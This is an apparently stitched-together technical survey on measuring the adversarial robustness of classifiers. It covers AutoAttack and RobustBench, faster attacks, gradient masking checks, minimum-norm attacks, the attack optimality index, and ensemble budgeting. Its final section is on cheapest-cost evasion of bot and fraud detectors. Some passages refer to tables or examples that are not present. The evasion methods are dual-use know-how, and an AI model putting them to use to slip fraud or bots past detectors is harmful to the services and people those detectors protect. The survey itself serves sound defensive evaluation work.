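RobustBench, the public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Each ranking uses a single perturbation size. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the ℓ∞ limit is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes. If another attack lowers a model's accuracy further, RobustBench also records the lower figure, but in the results that Pan and colleagues list, this correction never exceeds 0.06 points.

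The top of the CIFAR-10 ranking has changed slowly. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) still lists a 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues in first place. Pan and colleagues spent 114.6 hours on this network, which fails on more than a quarter of the images under changes of 8/255.

The choice of perturbation size also affects how models rank. Scionis and colleagues recomputed AutoAttack's rankings at ten sizes. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 models moved by at least five places somewhere in that range, and under ℓ∞ on ImageNet all ten moved by at least two. The ℓ∞ changes are less serious than they sound, because the researchers observed only one pair that changes order beyond the standard size. Most of the ℓ∞ changes probably happen at smaller sizes, where all the models still do fairly well.

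Changing the norm makes a much bigger difference. One CIFAR-10 model in their set classifies 66.5% of inputs correctly under attack at the standard ℓ∞ size, but only 9.1% at an ℓ1 size of 12. RobustBench has no ℓ1 ranking, so its readers wouldn't see this drop.

### Cheaper tests

The first well-known attempt to speed up AutoAttack was adaptive AutoAttack, which Liu, Cheng and colleagues introduced in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022). Their method learns from earlier inputs which starting directions tend to work, and stops attacking inputs that look hard to break. They reported lower robust accuracies than AutoAttack on nearly 50 models, with about a tenth of the iterations. However, an input dropped early counts as robust even if a longer search would have broken it. AutoAE (2023) instead builds a sequence of attacks, adding at each stage the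 attack and number of steps that help most at the chosen ε.

Pan and colleagues went much further with their Constraint Relaxation Attack. It starts with a short PGD run, then targets each of the most likely wrong classes in turn. Its new feature is that the search may temporarily leave the allowed region. The 150 steps are divided into five intervals of 30, and the step size α is half of ε in the first interval and halves in each later one. For the first ten steps of an interval, the limit is ε + α. It then returns to ε, drops to ε − α for one step, and goes back to ε. With ε = 8/255, the limit in the first interval is therefore 12/255 at the start and 4/255 for one later step, while the second interval starts with a limit of 10/255. The attack always trims the candidate to the true limit, ε, before testing whether the classifier errs, so every success it reports is valid.

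Pan and colleagues compared the new attack with AutoAttack under ℓ∞ on 105 models from RobustBench. The new attack left a lower robust accuracy on 95 of them, with 38.3 times fewer forward passes and 15.9 times fewer backward passes on average. On the network in the table above, it reduced robust accuracy to 67.55% with 104 forward and 62 backward passes. The differences in accuracy are small, typically 0.1 or 0.2 points, but they aren't due to luck. The new attack succeeded on 18 images where AutoAttack failed, and when Pan and colleagues ran AutoAttack on these with 100 different random seeds, it failed every time on ten of them.

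The paper's control experiment raises some doubt about where the speed comes from. With the relaxation switched off and everything else unchanged, robust accuracy rose by only 0.12 to 0.27 points on the six models with reported figures, which put it level with AutoAttack's or within 0.1 points of it. So a plain attack on a few well-chosen wrong classes, with a good loss and a shrinking step size, seems to be about as strong as AutoAttack on these models and needs only a small fraction of the computation. Relaxation adds a little strength, but much of the saving in computation must come from omitting Square Attack and from restarting only on the inputs close to failing.

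The main reason for caution is that the new attack relies on gradients throughout. Nearly all the strongest RobustBench models get their robustness from adversarial training (training on adversarial examples), which tends to leave gradients usable, so the 105 results don't show how the attack would do against a defence that hides them. It looks like a good way to save compute when comparing many adversarially trained models or following one model through training, but it would be a mistake to replace AutoAttack with it on an unfamiliar defence.

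Scionis and colleagues fix the number of passes, then choose attacks that fit within it, aiming to recover the whole robustness curve. At AutoAttack's own ℓ∞ perturbation size, their selection matched or beat AutoAttack on only 5 of the 13 held-out models, even with 12,000 passes per input, though it trailed by only 0.2 points on average.

Some researchers run only part of the standard test. Wang, who had one consumer graphics card, evaluated CIFAR models on a fixed 25% of the test images, with 40 steps per attack instead of 100 and without FAB. Wang reports accuracies about 0.5% higher than those on the leaderboard. For three CIFAR-10 models that also appear in Pan and colleagues' results, the excess is 0.0, 0.4 and 0.6 points. Some of that variation will come from the smaller sample rather than the weaker attack.

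Using fewer images cuts the computation by at least a factor of four. Shortening the gradient attacks probably saves less than one would expect, because Wang kept Square Attack, which accounts for most of the forward passes. Wang argues that the overestimate of robustness doesn't matter for comparisons, since every model in the paper was tested the same way. That holds only if the shortened attack misses about as many vulnerable inputs on one model as on another. This assumption is weakest when comparing ordinary networks with a defence that disturbs gradients, as Wang did.

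### When the attack fails and the defence gets the credit

Gradient masking occurs when a classifier has adversarial examples within ε, but its gradients don't lead an attack to them. People who design defences often cause it unintentionally.

Suppose a filter rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before classification. A pixel of 0.62 becomes 0.6, even after a tiny change, so the gradient through the filter is zero and PGD makes no progress. But raising the pixel by 0.04 makes it 0.7. The filter hardly limits the attacker, yet measured robust accuracy may jump nearly to the level of plain accuracy. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found a simple remedy in 2018, which is to use the real filter on the forward pass while treating it on the backward pass as if it returned its input unchanged. Carlini and colleagues suggest this for any component whose output stays close to its input.

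Random components can also make gradients unreliable. If the classifier adds fresh noise to each input, a gradient computed for one draw of the noise may point the wrong way for the next. The attack then has to average over many draws at each step, which multiplies the number of passes. Adversarial training can also mask gradients if it uses a weak attack, such as the one-step method. The network may learn to make its gradient useless in the immediate neighborhood of each training input instead of becoming harder to fool.

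Poor attack settings have the same effect, even when the defence does nothing to hinder the attack. PGD can reach the edge of the allowed region only if the step size times the number of steps is at least ε. Twenty steps of 0.1/255 cover at most 2/255, so a test intended to cover 8/255 would cover only a quarter of that. If a step is as long as 2ε, every feature with a nonzero gradient lands on one of its two limits each time, and the search never tries the values in between. According to Carlini and colleagues, settings like these can change success rates by an order of magnitude. They also cite a case in which gradient descent needed a million iterations.

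An unsuitable loss can be harder to spot. The classifier with the rescaled logits has no filter or randomness and looks like any other network, but an attack using cross-entropy would still make it appear almost perfectly robust.

Wang's defence is a real example. It replaces the last layer of a robust network with a rule that assigns each input to the class with the nearest prototype, a typical point for that class. Part of each prototype depends on the labels that the old last layer gives to the current batch of inputs. When a small change flips one of those labels, the prototype jumps, and a gradient computed before the jump doesn't predict what happens after it. An early version, which used only these batch prototypes, looked robust, but adversarial examples computed against the old last layer also fooled it. Wang then mixed in stable prototypes averaged over the training data.

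To test the final version, Wang ran the gradient attack on two stand-ins, the old last layer and a smoothed copy of the new rule, and then tried the resulting images on the real classifier. Wang also ran Square Attack directly on the real classifier. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 was 0.4 to 5.6 points higher than that of the original networks. Wang is unusually open about the masking, and the test is much better than running AutoAttack and trusting the result. Still, the original networks were attacked using their own gradients, while the new classifier was mostly tested on images made for its stand-ins, so some of the smaller gains could disappear under an attack that fits the defence better.

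### Checks on the attack

Carlini and colleagues list relations that must hold if an attack works properly. For example, allowing larger changes can't make an attack less successful, and at some size it must succeed on every input. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into uniform grey, so if a classifier still beats random guessing at that size, the attack is broken. Most of these relations take little compute to check because a sample of inputs is enough. All of the checks can miss faults, in some cases because of how they work.

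| Check | What it can expose | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Many steps do better than one | Coding errors, steps that are too long | Both attacks stall at the same flat spot |
| Doubling the steps changes nothing | A search that stopped too early | A gradient of zero, which stays zero however long the search runs |
| Success rises with ε and reaches 100% | A broken attack | An attack that fails only at small sizes |
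| Gradient attacks beat gradient-free ones on each input | Masked gradients | A randomised defence that defeats both |
| Examples from a similar, undefended model work less often than direct attacks | Masked gradients | A substitute too unlike the real model |
| 10,000 or more random changes per input find nothing new | Gross failures | Most adversarial examples, which random search rarely hits |

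The comparison with gradient-free attacks is probably the most useful of these, and is why AutoAttack includes Square Attack. A white-box attacker can do anything that a black-box attacker can, so if a black-box attack breaks inputs that the white-box attack failed to break, the white-box attack has a fault. Such failures are easy to spot in AutoAttack's cascade, because any input that Square Attack breaks has already survived the gradient-based attacks before it.

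Attacks have to be compared input by input. Suppose one attack breaks 30 of 100 inputs and another also breaks 30, with 10 in common. Each leaves an accuracy of 70%, so an evaluator who reports the lower of the two figures would report 70%. But together the attacks break 50 inputs, so robust accuracy is at most 50%.

Carlini and colleagues say their list is neither necessary nor sufficient. They expect that some useless defences satisfy every item, and they note that some of the strongest known defences don't satisfy them all.

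Pintor and colleagues turned part of this advice into software in *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2022). The software monitors a running attack for six warning signs and suggests a repair for each. One sign is a missing or zero gradient. Another is an error in the attack code that discards a successful change and returns a later one that fails. The indicators use the attack's own records, so they add little computation. However, they detect only known kinds of failure, and a search that progresses smoothly to the wrong local maximum may not trigger any of them.

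Durgule's experiments suggest caution in drawing conclusions from a smooth run. He trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothes, and recorded every PGD step for 3,000 correctly classified images per model. Adversarially trained models with substantially different robust accuracies had similar average loss curves and similar agreement between successive gradients. The number of steps before the first error separated the models better, but measuring that is close to measuring robust accuracy itself. These were small networks on an easy task, so the result may not carry over to larger ones.

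In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), Zimmermann and colleagues test whether an attack can find adversarial examples that are known to exist. They keep the defended network but replace its last layer with a new two-class one, fitted around a single test input so that there is an adversarial example within ε. Then they run the attack, and repeat this for many inputs. If the attack often misses these examples, its failures on the original classifier are weak evidence that it is robust. They applied the test to 13 published defences that later attacks had broken. The original evaluations failed it in 11 cases, whereas the stronger attacks passed.

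This test is the most convincing of the three approaches because it measures how often the attack fails instead of looking for symptoms of failure. However, an attack can pass the test and still be too weak, because the planted examples may be easier to find than the natural ones. The test also replaces the last layer, so it can hide a fault there. Replacing that layer would remove any rescaling of the logits, and Wang's defence consists almost entirely of a new last layer.

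### Attacks built for one defence

An adaptive attack is one that an expert designs for the particular defence under test. Carlini and colleagues consider an evaluation without one to be of very limited use, because the settings of every standard attack were chosen using past defences. This objection also applies to AutoAttack. Its designers fixed its components in 2020, and since then anyone tuning a defence has been able to test it against AutoAttack along the way.

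Designing an attack for a particular defence takes mostly reading and thinking, and few passes through the classifier. For Wang's defence, somebody had to notice that the label assignment made the gradients unreliable, see that the old last layer could serve as a stand-in, and construct the smoothed copy. The new attack also needs its own test, since it is easy to write one that never works. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying it first on a defence known to be broken. They also suggest removing the components of the defence being evaluated one at a time. If the classifier still looks robust without the supposedly protective component, the attack is faulty.

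There aren't enough people to do this for every defence. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues estimated that one paper re-examines earlier defences for every ten that propose new ones. Published code and trained models help a good deal, because without them evaluators spend most of their time rebuilding the defence.

AI agents might take over some of this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a language model can break a published defence, given its code and no human help. The agent that did best on simplified, homework-style defences broke 75% of them, but only 13% of defences in the form researchers had released. An agent with a stronger language model broke 54% of the simplified defences and 21% of the released ones.

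The gap suggests that disorganized research code was a bigger obstacle than the known attack ideas. The scores come from models of early 2025, and coding agents have improved a great deal since, so current agents would probably score higher. Even an unreliable agent could be worth running for an evaluator on a small budget, since any adversarial example it finds is easy to verify.

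## Smallest-perturbation attacks and how close they come to the best known result

A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change to each input that fools the classifier and returns the size of that change, whereas a fixed-size attack shows only whether it found a successful change within ε.

Searching for the smallest perturbation is harder because the attack has to cause an error and keep the change small at the same time. One approach, used by the Carlini-Wagner attack of 2017, is to minimise the size of the change plus a constant c times a loss that is lower when the classifier is wrong. If c is too small, the classifier stays right, and if it is too large, the change is bigger than necessary, so the attack has to try many values. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) call such methods slow for this reason in *AttackBench*, their comparison of attacks.

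Pintor (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, got rid of c by letting the limit ε move during the run. Each iteration of the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) has two steps:

1. If the current altered input fools the classifier, tighten the limit. Otherwise loosen it.
2. Move the input a set distance in the direction that the gradient gives, then pull it back inside the limit.

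For example, the linear detector from earlier gives its flagged input a score of 10. Moving straight against the weights lowers the score by 5 per unit, so the smallest successful ℓ2 change is 2. The attack starts with no limit on the size of the change and takes steps of 0.9. After three steps the change is 2.7, the score is −3.5 and the input passes. The attack then sets a limit 5% lower, at 2.57, and shrinks the change to fit. The input still passes, so the limit keeps dropping, to 2.44, 2.31, 2.20, 2.09 and 1.98. At 1.98 the score is 0.08 and the detector flags the input again, so the limit rises by 5% to 2.08, where the input passes. The attack keeps the smallest successful change so far, now 2.08. Both the step size and the 5% adjustment shrink during the run, so the swings around 2 get narrower.

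Published descriptions of FMN differ on the starting limit. *HO-FMN* (2024) starts at infinity so that the first steps can explore freely, while *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (2023) lists a starting limit of 0. Scionis and colleagues adapted APGD, AutoAttack's gradient search, into a minimum-norm attack called APGDmin, which instead starts from a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary. That estimate would be exactly 2 on the linear detector but is only a guess on a neural network, where any of these searches can also settle near a part of the boundary that isn't the closest.

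### Why one run gives the whole curve

Robust accuracy at ε is the fraction of inputs whose distance is larger than ε, so once the evaluator has a distance for each input, sorting the distances gives the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε without running the model again. Since every distance is an upper bound on the true minimum, this curve lies on or above the true one.

A fixed-size attack gives one point on the curve per run. Scionis and colleagues had to run AutoAttack at ten perturbation sizes for each model to approximate its curve. If robust accuracy averages 45% across those ten runs, the rough formula from the previous section gives a total of about 45,000 passes per input.

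Cinà and colleagues also turn fixed-size attacks into minimum-norm ones by searching for the smallest ε that works. They double ε after each failure or halve it after each success until they have one size that works and one that doesn't, then keep testing the midpoint. On the linear detector under ℓ∞, starting at 1, the attack fails at 1 and succeeds at 2 and 1.5. After ten runs, the smallest size that worked is 1.4297, and the true minimum is 1.4286. But each of the ten runs gets only a tenth of the passes.

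A minimum-norm curve describes attacks that count as successful if the classifier is wrong, however narrowly. To test for confident errors, an evaluator can require a minimum margin between the two highest scores, as the Carlini-Wagner loss allows.

### The attack frontier and the optimality index

Two minimum-norm attacks often return different distances for the same input. The evaluator can keep the smaller one, and doing this for every input over a whole pool of attacks gives the attack frontier:

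$$d_*(x) = \min_{a \in \text{pool}} d_a(x).$$

Cinà and colleagues score each attack by how close its curve comes to the frontier's curve. Write ρ_a for the robustness curve that attack a finds, ρ_* for the frontier's, and ε_min for the size at which the frontier's curve reaches zero. In the notation of Scionis and colleagues, the attack optimality index is

$$\mathrm{AOI}(a) = \frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min} - \int_0^{\varepsilon_{\min}} \rho_a(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min} - \int_0^{\varepsilon_{\min}} \rho_*(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon}.$$

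The product ρ(0)ε_min is the area under the curve of a classifier that no attack could fool with a perturbation of size ε_min or smaller. An attack that never succeeds scores 0, and one that matches the frontier on every input scores 1.

Take two attacks and three inputs, all of which the classifier gets right before any change:

| Input | Attack A | Attack B | Frontier | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
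| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Area up to 3 | 7/3 | 7/3 | 2 | |
| Index | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | |

Here ε_min is 3, and the area under a curve is the average distance, with distances above 3 counted as 3. Attack A scores (3 − 7/3)/(3 − 2) = 0.67, and so does B. Together they score 1 whatever the true minima are, because the pool contains only these two attacks. The pair's best distances are larger than the true minima in the last column on every input, and the pair's index computed against those minima would be only 0.4.

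The formula has a simpler form that makes its behaviour easier to see. Over the inputs that the classifier gets right,

$$\mathrm{AOI}(a) = \frac{\sum_x \max(0,\ \varepsilon_{\min} - d_a(x))}{\sum_x (\varepsilon_{\min} - d_*(x))}.$$

For attack A this is (2 + 0 + 0)/(2 + 1 + 0). The third input adds nothing to either sum, so failing on it completely would not change the ratio. Inputs that are easy to fool affect the ratio much more than inputs that are hard to fool.

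One very robust input can also raise every score. If we add a fourth input on which both attacks find a distance of 10, ε_min becomes 10 and attack A's index rises from 0.67 to 22/24, or 0.92, even though A does no better on the first three inputs. An index of 99% therefore doesn't mean the distances are within 1% of the best known ones.

### How 102 implementations compare

Cinà and colleagues computed the index for 102 implementations of 20 attacks, drawn from the original code and six software libraries. They attacked five CIFAR-10 models, one of which they chose because it hides its gradients, and four ImageNet models. (The preprint speaks of 815 configurations, but its own breakdown adds up to 650.)

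Each attack kept its default settings, apart from a few adjustments to fit the limit of 2,000 passes per input. The benchmark wraps the model in code that counts the passes. When an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns correct predictions and zero gradients, so the attack keeps running but makes no further progress. The wrapper also saves the smallest successful change from the run, because some implementations return the last change they tried.

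These were the best attacks, by average index in per cent:

| Norm | Best on CIFAR-10 | Best on ImageNet | FMN on CIFAR-10 | FMN on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4 | σ-zero, 99.8 | 85.3 | 87.5 |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2 | APGD, 98.0 | 90.4 | outside top five |
| ℓ2 | DDN and APGD, 92.9 | DDN, 98.6 | 90.8 | 97.1 |
| ℓ∞ | targeted APGD, 97.6 | targeted APGD, 99.2 | outside top five | 98.2 |

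σ-zero, PDPGD and DDN are minimum-norm attacks like FMN. APGD is a fixed-size attack that needed the doubling and halving search, so its high scores are a surprise. It can be slow in this role, though. Under ℓ1 on ImageNet it took three times as long as PDPGD for less than one extra point. The leading attacks mostly ignore the length of the gradient and use only its direction, and most of them shorten their steps over time.

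In the abstract of their 2021 paper, Pintor et al. reported that FMN clearly beat earlier ℓ0 attacks. Three years later, FMN trailed σ-zero by more than 12 points, so an evaluation using only FMN would have overstated ℓ0 robustness without any sign of the error. No attack averaged 100%, so even the best one sometimes misses a smaller perturbation that another attack finds.

The choice of software mattered much more than the choice among good attacks. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original APGD code scored 90.9% and the version in the ART library about 26%. ART starts from five random points by default instead of one, and the extra starts used up the passes before the search reached small perturbations. Under ℓ2 on ImageNet, two other versions of APGD scored 95.9% and 36.2%, apparently because they use different losses. Some of the difference between libraries comes from the benchmark's limit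 on passes, without which five starts would be a sensible default. Still, a careless choice of library can lower the score by 60 points, while using the second-best attack usually lowers it by one or two. The researchers also found five bugs, most of which crash the attack.

### Splitting a pass budget among attacks

Running every attack on every input would reach the frontier but take far too many passes. Scionis and colleagues therefore looked for a good way to divide a limited number of passes among the attacks. Their pool has seven minimum-norm attacks, including FMN, σ-zero and APGDmin. Each attack can also target one of the nine most likely wrong classes, and most can restart from five random points. A single run can use up to 1,000 passes, in blocks of 100.

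Their method is greedy: it starts with nothing and repeatedly chooses the increase in passes that raises the average index most per added pass. In the three-input example, suppose A needs 100 passes to reach its distances and B needs 200. Either alone would raise the index by 0.67, so the method takes A first because it needs fewer passes. B then adds only 0.33, since A already has the best result on the first input.

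The ensembles were built on 17 image models and tested on 13 others, with 1,000 images per model and budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image. Under ℓ∞, the 4,000-pass ensemble gives FMN 800 passes and the two versions of APGDmin the other 3,200, more than half of them for restarts. Under ℓ1, FMN gets 300. The average index on the 13 held-out models was always within 0.4 points of the average on the 17.

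This is how the 12,000-pass ensembles compare with AutoAttack on the held-out models:

| Norm | AutoAttack's mean index (%) | Ensemble's mean index (%) | Models where ensemble matches or beats AutoAttack's index | Models where it does so at AutoAttack's reference size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8 | 98.9 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| ℓ2 | 97.1 | 99.6 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2 | 99.6 | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

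The ℓ2 result is the most convincing. On one ImageNet model, AutoAttack left a robust accuracy of 20.3% at the reference size, and the ensemble brought it down to 15.5%. On the four CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ2 changes, the two methods' results differ by at most 0.1 points. The larger gaps are on models trained against ℓ∞ changes, which suggests AutoAttack is less dependable under a norm the defence wasn't built for.

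The case for the ensembles is weak under ℓ∞. AutoAttack's curve is drawn as straight lines between ten points, which lowers its index wherever the real curve dips below a line. The average indices are only 0.4 points apart, so this could account for some of the difference. AutoAttack also isn't in the pool of attacks that defines the frontier, so the frontier can miss perturbations that AutoAttack finds. On one ImageNet model, the ensemble has an index of 99.37% but leaves robust accuracy at 33.1%. AutoAttack lowers robust accuracy to 32.2% with about a quarter of the passes, so it breaks at least nine images in 1,000 that the ensemble misses.

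Tripling the budget from 4,000 to 12,000 passes raised the average index by 1.1 points under ℓ1, 0.7 under ℓ2 and 0.3 under ℓ∞. The extra 8,000 passes seem to add little for someone who only needs an ℓ∞ curve.

### What a greedy method could guarantee

Scionis and colleagues call their method a heuristic and prove nothing about how good its choices are. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022), which introduced AutoAE, proves a bound for a similar method at one fixed ε. On a given defence and set of training inputs, its greedy ensemble breaks at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) as many inputs as the best possible ensemble with the same number of steps. If the best ensemble breaks 50 inputs, the greedy one breaks at least 32.

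The proof uses diminishing returns, meaning that adding an attack to an ensemble breaks no more new inputs than adding it to a subset of that ensemble would. Suppose the best ensemble uses T steps and breaks 50 more inputs than the current one. Then at least one of its attacks, added now, would break at least 50/T new inputs per step. The greedy choice breaks at least as many per step, so if it uses t steps, it closes at least a fraction t/T of the 50-input gap. The same argument applies to each later choice, so after T steps at most 1/e of the original gap is left.

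The optimality index also has diminishing returns. The simpler form of the formula counts only the best attack's result on each input, and the better that result already is, the less another attack can improve it. B's drop from 0.67 to 0.33 is an example. So if the method could add any attack at any time, the same kind of guarantee should be possible.

The actual method can't give a run aimed at a less likely wrong class more passes than a run aimed at a more likely one. If only the run aimed at the ninth most likely wrong class helps on some model, the method would first have to spend passes on eight runs that gain nothing. Because it stops when no single increase improves the index, it would never reach the ninth run. In its current form, it therefore can't guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible index.

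Such a case is unlikely, and in practice a guarantee of 63% would add little. No allocation can score above 100%, and the 12,000-pass ensembles average about 99% or more on the models used to build them, so even a perfect allocation could gain only about one point there. Neither this figure nor a proof would show how far the results are from the true minima, or how well the ensembles would do on a new model.

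Only tests can show how well an attack ensemble works on new models. Liu and colleagues built their ensembles using two fairly weak defences, ranked 49th and 14th on their leaderboards, then applied the ensembles unchanged to 45 leading defences. They did at least as well as AutoAttack and another automatic method on all but one defence, though the improvements were small, often less than 0.1 points.

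### Comparing defences along the curve

Scionis and colleagues found that model rankings under AutoAttack change with the size of the perturbation. Two CIFAR-10 models tested under ℓ2 are an example. One was trained against ℓ∞ perturbations and the other against perturbations in three norms at once. At the reference size of 0.5, the first has a robust accuracy of 71.1% under AutoAttack, compared with 58.9% for the second. At larger sizes, the second model overtakes the first.

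Scionis and colleagues rank models without choosing a perturbation size by measuring the area under each model's curve. They divide it by the area for an imaginary model that matches the most robust real model in the set on each input. The second model scores slightly higher on this measure, 60.4% against 59.5%.

Neither ranking is wrong, but the area gives weight to large changes that may not matter to a particular defender. The researchers advise looking at the part of the curve that matters for the application. Rankings also depend on the choice of norm. The model that ranks first of 20 under ℓ∞ is in the bottom half under each of the other three norms.

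The nested budgets allow a shortcut when a new defence has to beat an established one. An evaluator who has already attacked the established model with 12,000 passes per image can start with 4,000 on the new one. If the new model's curve lies below the established model's at every size, the evaluator can reject the new model and save 8,000 passes per image. The larger ensembles contain all the runs of the smaller one, so more passes can only reduce the distances and lower the new model's curve further. In the researchers' example, the three-norm model has a robust accuracy of 36.0% at the ℓ∞ reference size after 4,000 passes, while the established model still has 66.7% after 12,000.

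This reasoning holds only if both evaluations use the same inputs. With two separate samples of 1,000 images and accuracies near 50%, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so chance could reverse a close result.

Scionis and colleagues conclude that the rejected model is less robust at every perturbation size, which is too strong a claim because both curves are only upper bounds on robust accuracy. The established model's true curve could also be much lower than the measured one, particularly if the model hides its gradients. The rule shows that the new model can't outperform the established one under this test. To show that the new model is less robust, the evaluator would need a certificate proving that the established model's robust accuracy is above 36.0%.

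### Costs and attacks outside the budget

The 12,000 passes don't include building the ensembles. Under ℓ∞ the pool has four basic attacks, counting the two losses of APGDmin separately. With five restarts and nine target classes, each attack needs 15 runs of up to 1,000 passes, so the pool needs up to 60,000 passes per image. For 17 models and 1,000 images each, that comes to as many as about a billion passes for one norm. An evaluator who uses the published ensembles doesn't have to repeat this work, and adding an attack to the pool requires only that attack's runs.

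But an ensemble's index on a new model is unknown until somebody runs the whole pool on that model. Someone who runs the ensemble for 12,000 passes gets a robustness curve, but has to assume that it is about as close to the frontier as the ensemble's curves were on the 13 held-out models.

That assumption is least safe when a defence disturbs gradients. Every attack in the pool is a white-box attack that relies on gradients, so if a defence misleads them all in the same way, the frontier will be far too high and the ensemble may still score close to 100% against that frontier. AutoAttack, by contrast, includes the black-box Square Attack as a check. The researchers acknowledge the problem and say that black-box attacks could join the pool if the cost unit were generalised. Until then, running Square Attack on a few hundred images would provide a check with little extra compute.

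### A wider pool that counts computing time

The pools so far consist of attacks that had already been published or adapted. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2022) splits eight known attacks into components and recombines them. It uses four losses, three ways of weighting features, three norms and four optimisers, with or without a random start and with or without a change of variables. This gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 576 attacks, of which 568 were new.

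Some of the new combinations were clearly better on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. To bring accuracy below 1%, the best new ℓ2 attack needed half the perturbation size of the Carlini-Wagner attack, while the best new ℓ∞ attack needed only 8% less than the best known one. Two known ℓ2 attacks, DeepFool and FAB, reduced accuracy sharply with tiny perturbations but never got it below 1%. They fail this test completely despite that early drop, which is a good reason to compare whole curves of accuracy against perturbation size.

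Their reference curve is the Pareto Ensemble Attack, a theoretical attack that uses, at each budget, whichever of the 576 attacks leaves the lowest accuracy. It is weaker than the attack frontier because it picks one attack for all inputs instead of the best one for each. In the earlier example, where two attacks each broke 30 of 100 inputs with 10 in common, the Pareto Ensemble Attack would leave 70% accuracy and the frontier 50%.

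The budget isn't only a distance either. It is

$$B = \|\delta\|_p + \theta \, T,$$

where T is the time needed to compute the adversarial example and θ says how much that time matters. The idea is reasonable, since an attacker who needs an answer within seconds can't use an attack that takes days. But it adds seconds to a distance, so the result depends on the hardware and on a value of θ that nobody has a clear way to set. Sheatsley and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2. Under ℓ∞ the ranking of the attacks hardly changed, while under ℓ0 it changed substantially as soon as time counted at all.

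More importantly, the rankings carry over badly from one setting to another. The study covers seven datasets, including phishing websites, two sets of network traffic and one of malware. None of the 576 attacks was best at every budget. Under ℓ∞, attacks that did well on one set of network traffic also did well on the other, but rankings from CIFAR-10 didn't carry over to any other dataset. Adversarial training also changed the rankings on MNIST under ℓ2, where the ten best attacks against an ordinary model had a median rank of 445 out of 576 against an adversarially trained one.

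These findings limit how far the ready-made ensembles can be trusted elsewhere. Scionis and colleagues tested theirs on held-out models, but these were all defended image classifiers from the same two datasets they had used to build the ensembles. An evaluator testing a phishing or malware detector would do better to build a new ensemble from a few models trained on the same kind of data. The attacks would also have to produce realistic web pages or programs, a constraint that Sheatsley and colleagues left out of their experiments.

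## Finding the cheapest evasion of bot, fraud and malware detectors

An attack on an image can change every pixel by any small amount, but someone trying to get a fake account, a stolen payment or a malicious program past a detector has far less freedom. An account has 40 tweets or 41, and a payment comes from an Android phone or an iPhone. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) gives the example of a fraud detector whose only inputs are the amount of a payment and the device that sent it. No norm gives a sensible size for a switch from Android to iPhone. Norms can measure a change in the amount, but fraudsters have no reason to keep that change small, since they gain more from getting $2,000 through than $200.

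Features like these also depend on one another. When a bot posts another tweet, its average number of likes per tweet usually changes too, so a search that changes one without the other may end at an account that nobody could create. Changing a feature can also cost money, and increasing it often costs a different amount from decreasing it. A norm doesn't reflect this difference because it counts both the same. In 2019, online services charged about $2 to write a tweet, while deleting one cost nothing.

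### Searching a graph of possible accounts

Kulynych and colleagues represent these restrictions as a graph. Each node is an account that the attacker could create, and each arrow is a single change with its price. Impossible changes have no arrow. The price of an evasion is the sum of the prices along its route, so the minimal adversarial cost is the price of the cheapest route from the attacker's account to any account that the detector lets through. The evaluator doesn't have to draw the whole graph in advance, because a program can list the possible changes to each account when the search reaches it.

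Uniform-cost search is a simple way to find the lowest-cost evasion. It keeps a list of the accounts reached so far, takes the one with the lowest cost, and checks whether it passes the detector. If it doesn't, the search adds every account one change away from it to the list. The first account that passes has the minimal cost, because the search has already ruled out every account with a lower cost. This works with any detector, but the search also tries changes that make the account look more like a bot.

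A* search (pronounced "A star") avoids much of that work. For each account, it adds the cost so far, g, to an estimate of the remaining cost, h, and it explores the account with the lowest sum next. It still finds a minimum-cost evasion as long as h is an admissible heuristic, meaning that h never exceeds the true remaining cost.

Suppose a detector flags an account while 7 − 2a − r is above 0. Both features start at 0, and raising either by one costs 1. No single change lowers the score by more than 2, so the remaining cost is at least the score divided by 2. (This is the distance formula for linear classifiers, in the ℓ1 norm.) A* expands these accounts:

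| Account (a, r) | Score | Cost so far, g | Estimate, h | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 7 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| (1, 0) | 5 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 0) | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| (3, 0) | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

Raising r instead of a increases the sum to 4, so A* leaves those accounts in the queue. From (3, 0) the search reaches (4, 0) and (3, 1), which both pass after four changes. Three changes can lower the score by at most 6, so four is the minimum. Uniform-cost search must expand all ten accounts that take fewer than four changes before returning the same answer. Ties can add to both counts. Three flagged accounts also have a sum of 4, and if A* expands them first, it expands seven accounts instead of four.

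The guarantee holds because, until the search ends, its list always contains an account on a minimal-cost route, reached at the lowest possible cost. For that account, g plus the true remaining cost equals the minimal cost, c*. Since h is never larger than the remaining cost, g + h is at most c*. An account that passes but costs more than c* has a larger g + h, so the search never takes it first.

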